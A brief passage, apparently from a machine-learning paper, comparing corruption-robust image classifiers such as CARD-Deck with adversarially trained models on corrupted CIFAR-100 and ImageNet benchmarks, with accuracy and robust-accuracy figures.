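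The gap between corruption specialists and robust models also widens on harder datasets. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, CARD-Deck scores 71.1%, while the best adversarially trained model in Croce and colleagues' list scores 57.0% and has a robust accuracy of 31.9%. That list has no L2 models for CIFAR-100, although L2 training gives the best joint results on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the best model for corruptions is a vision transformer that scores 67.6%. The only adversarially trained entry scores 36.1% and has a robust accuracy of 38.1% at an L-infinity radius of 4/255.
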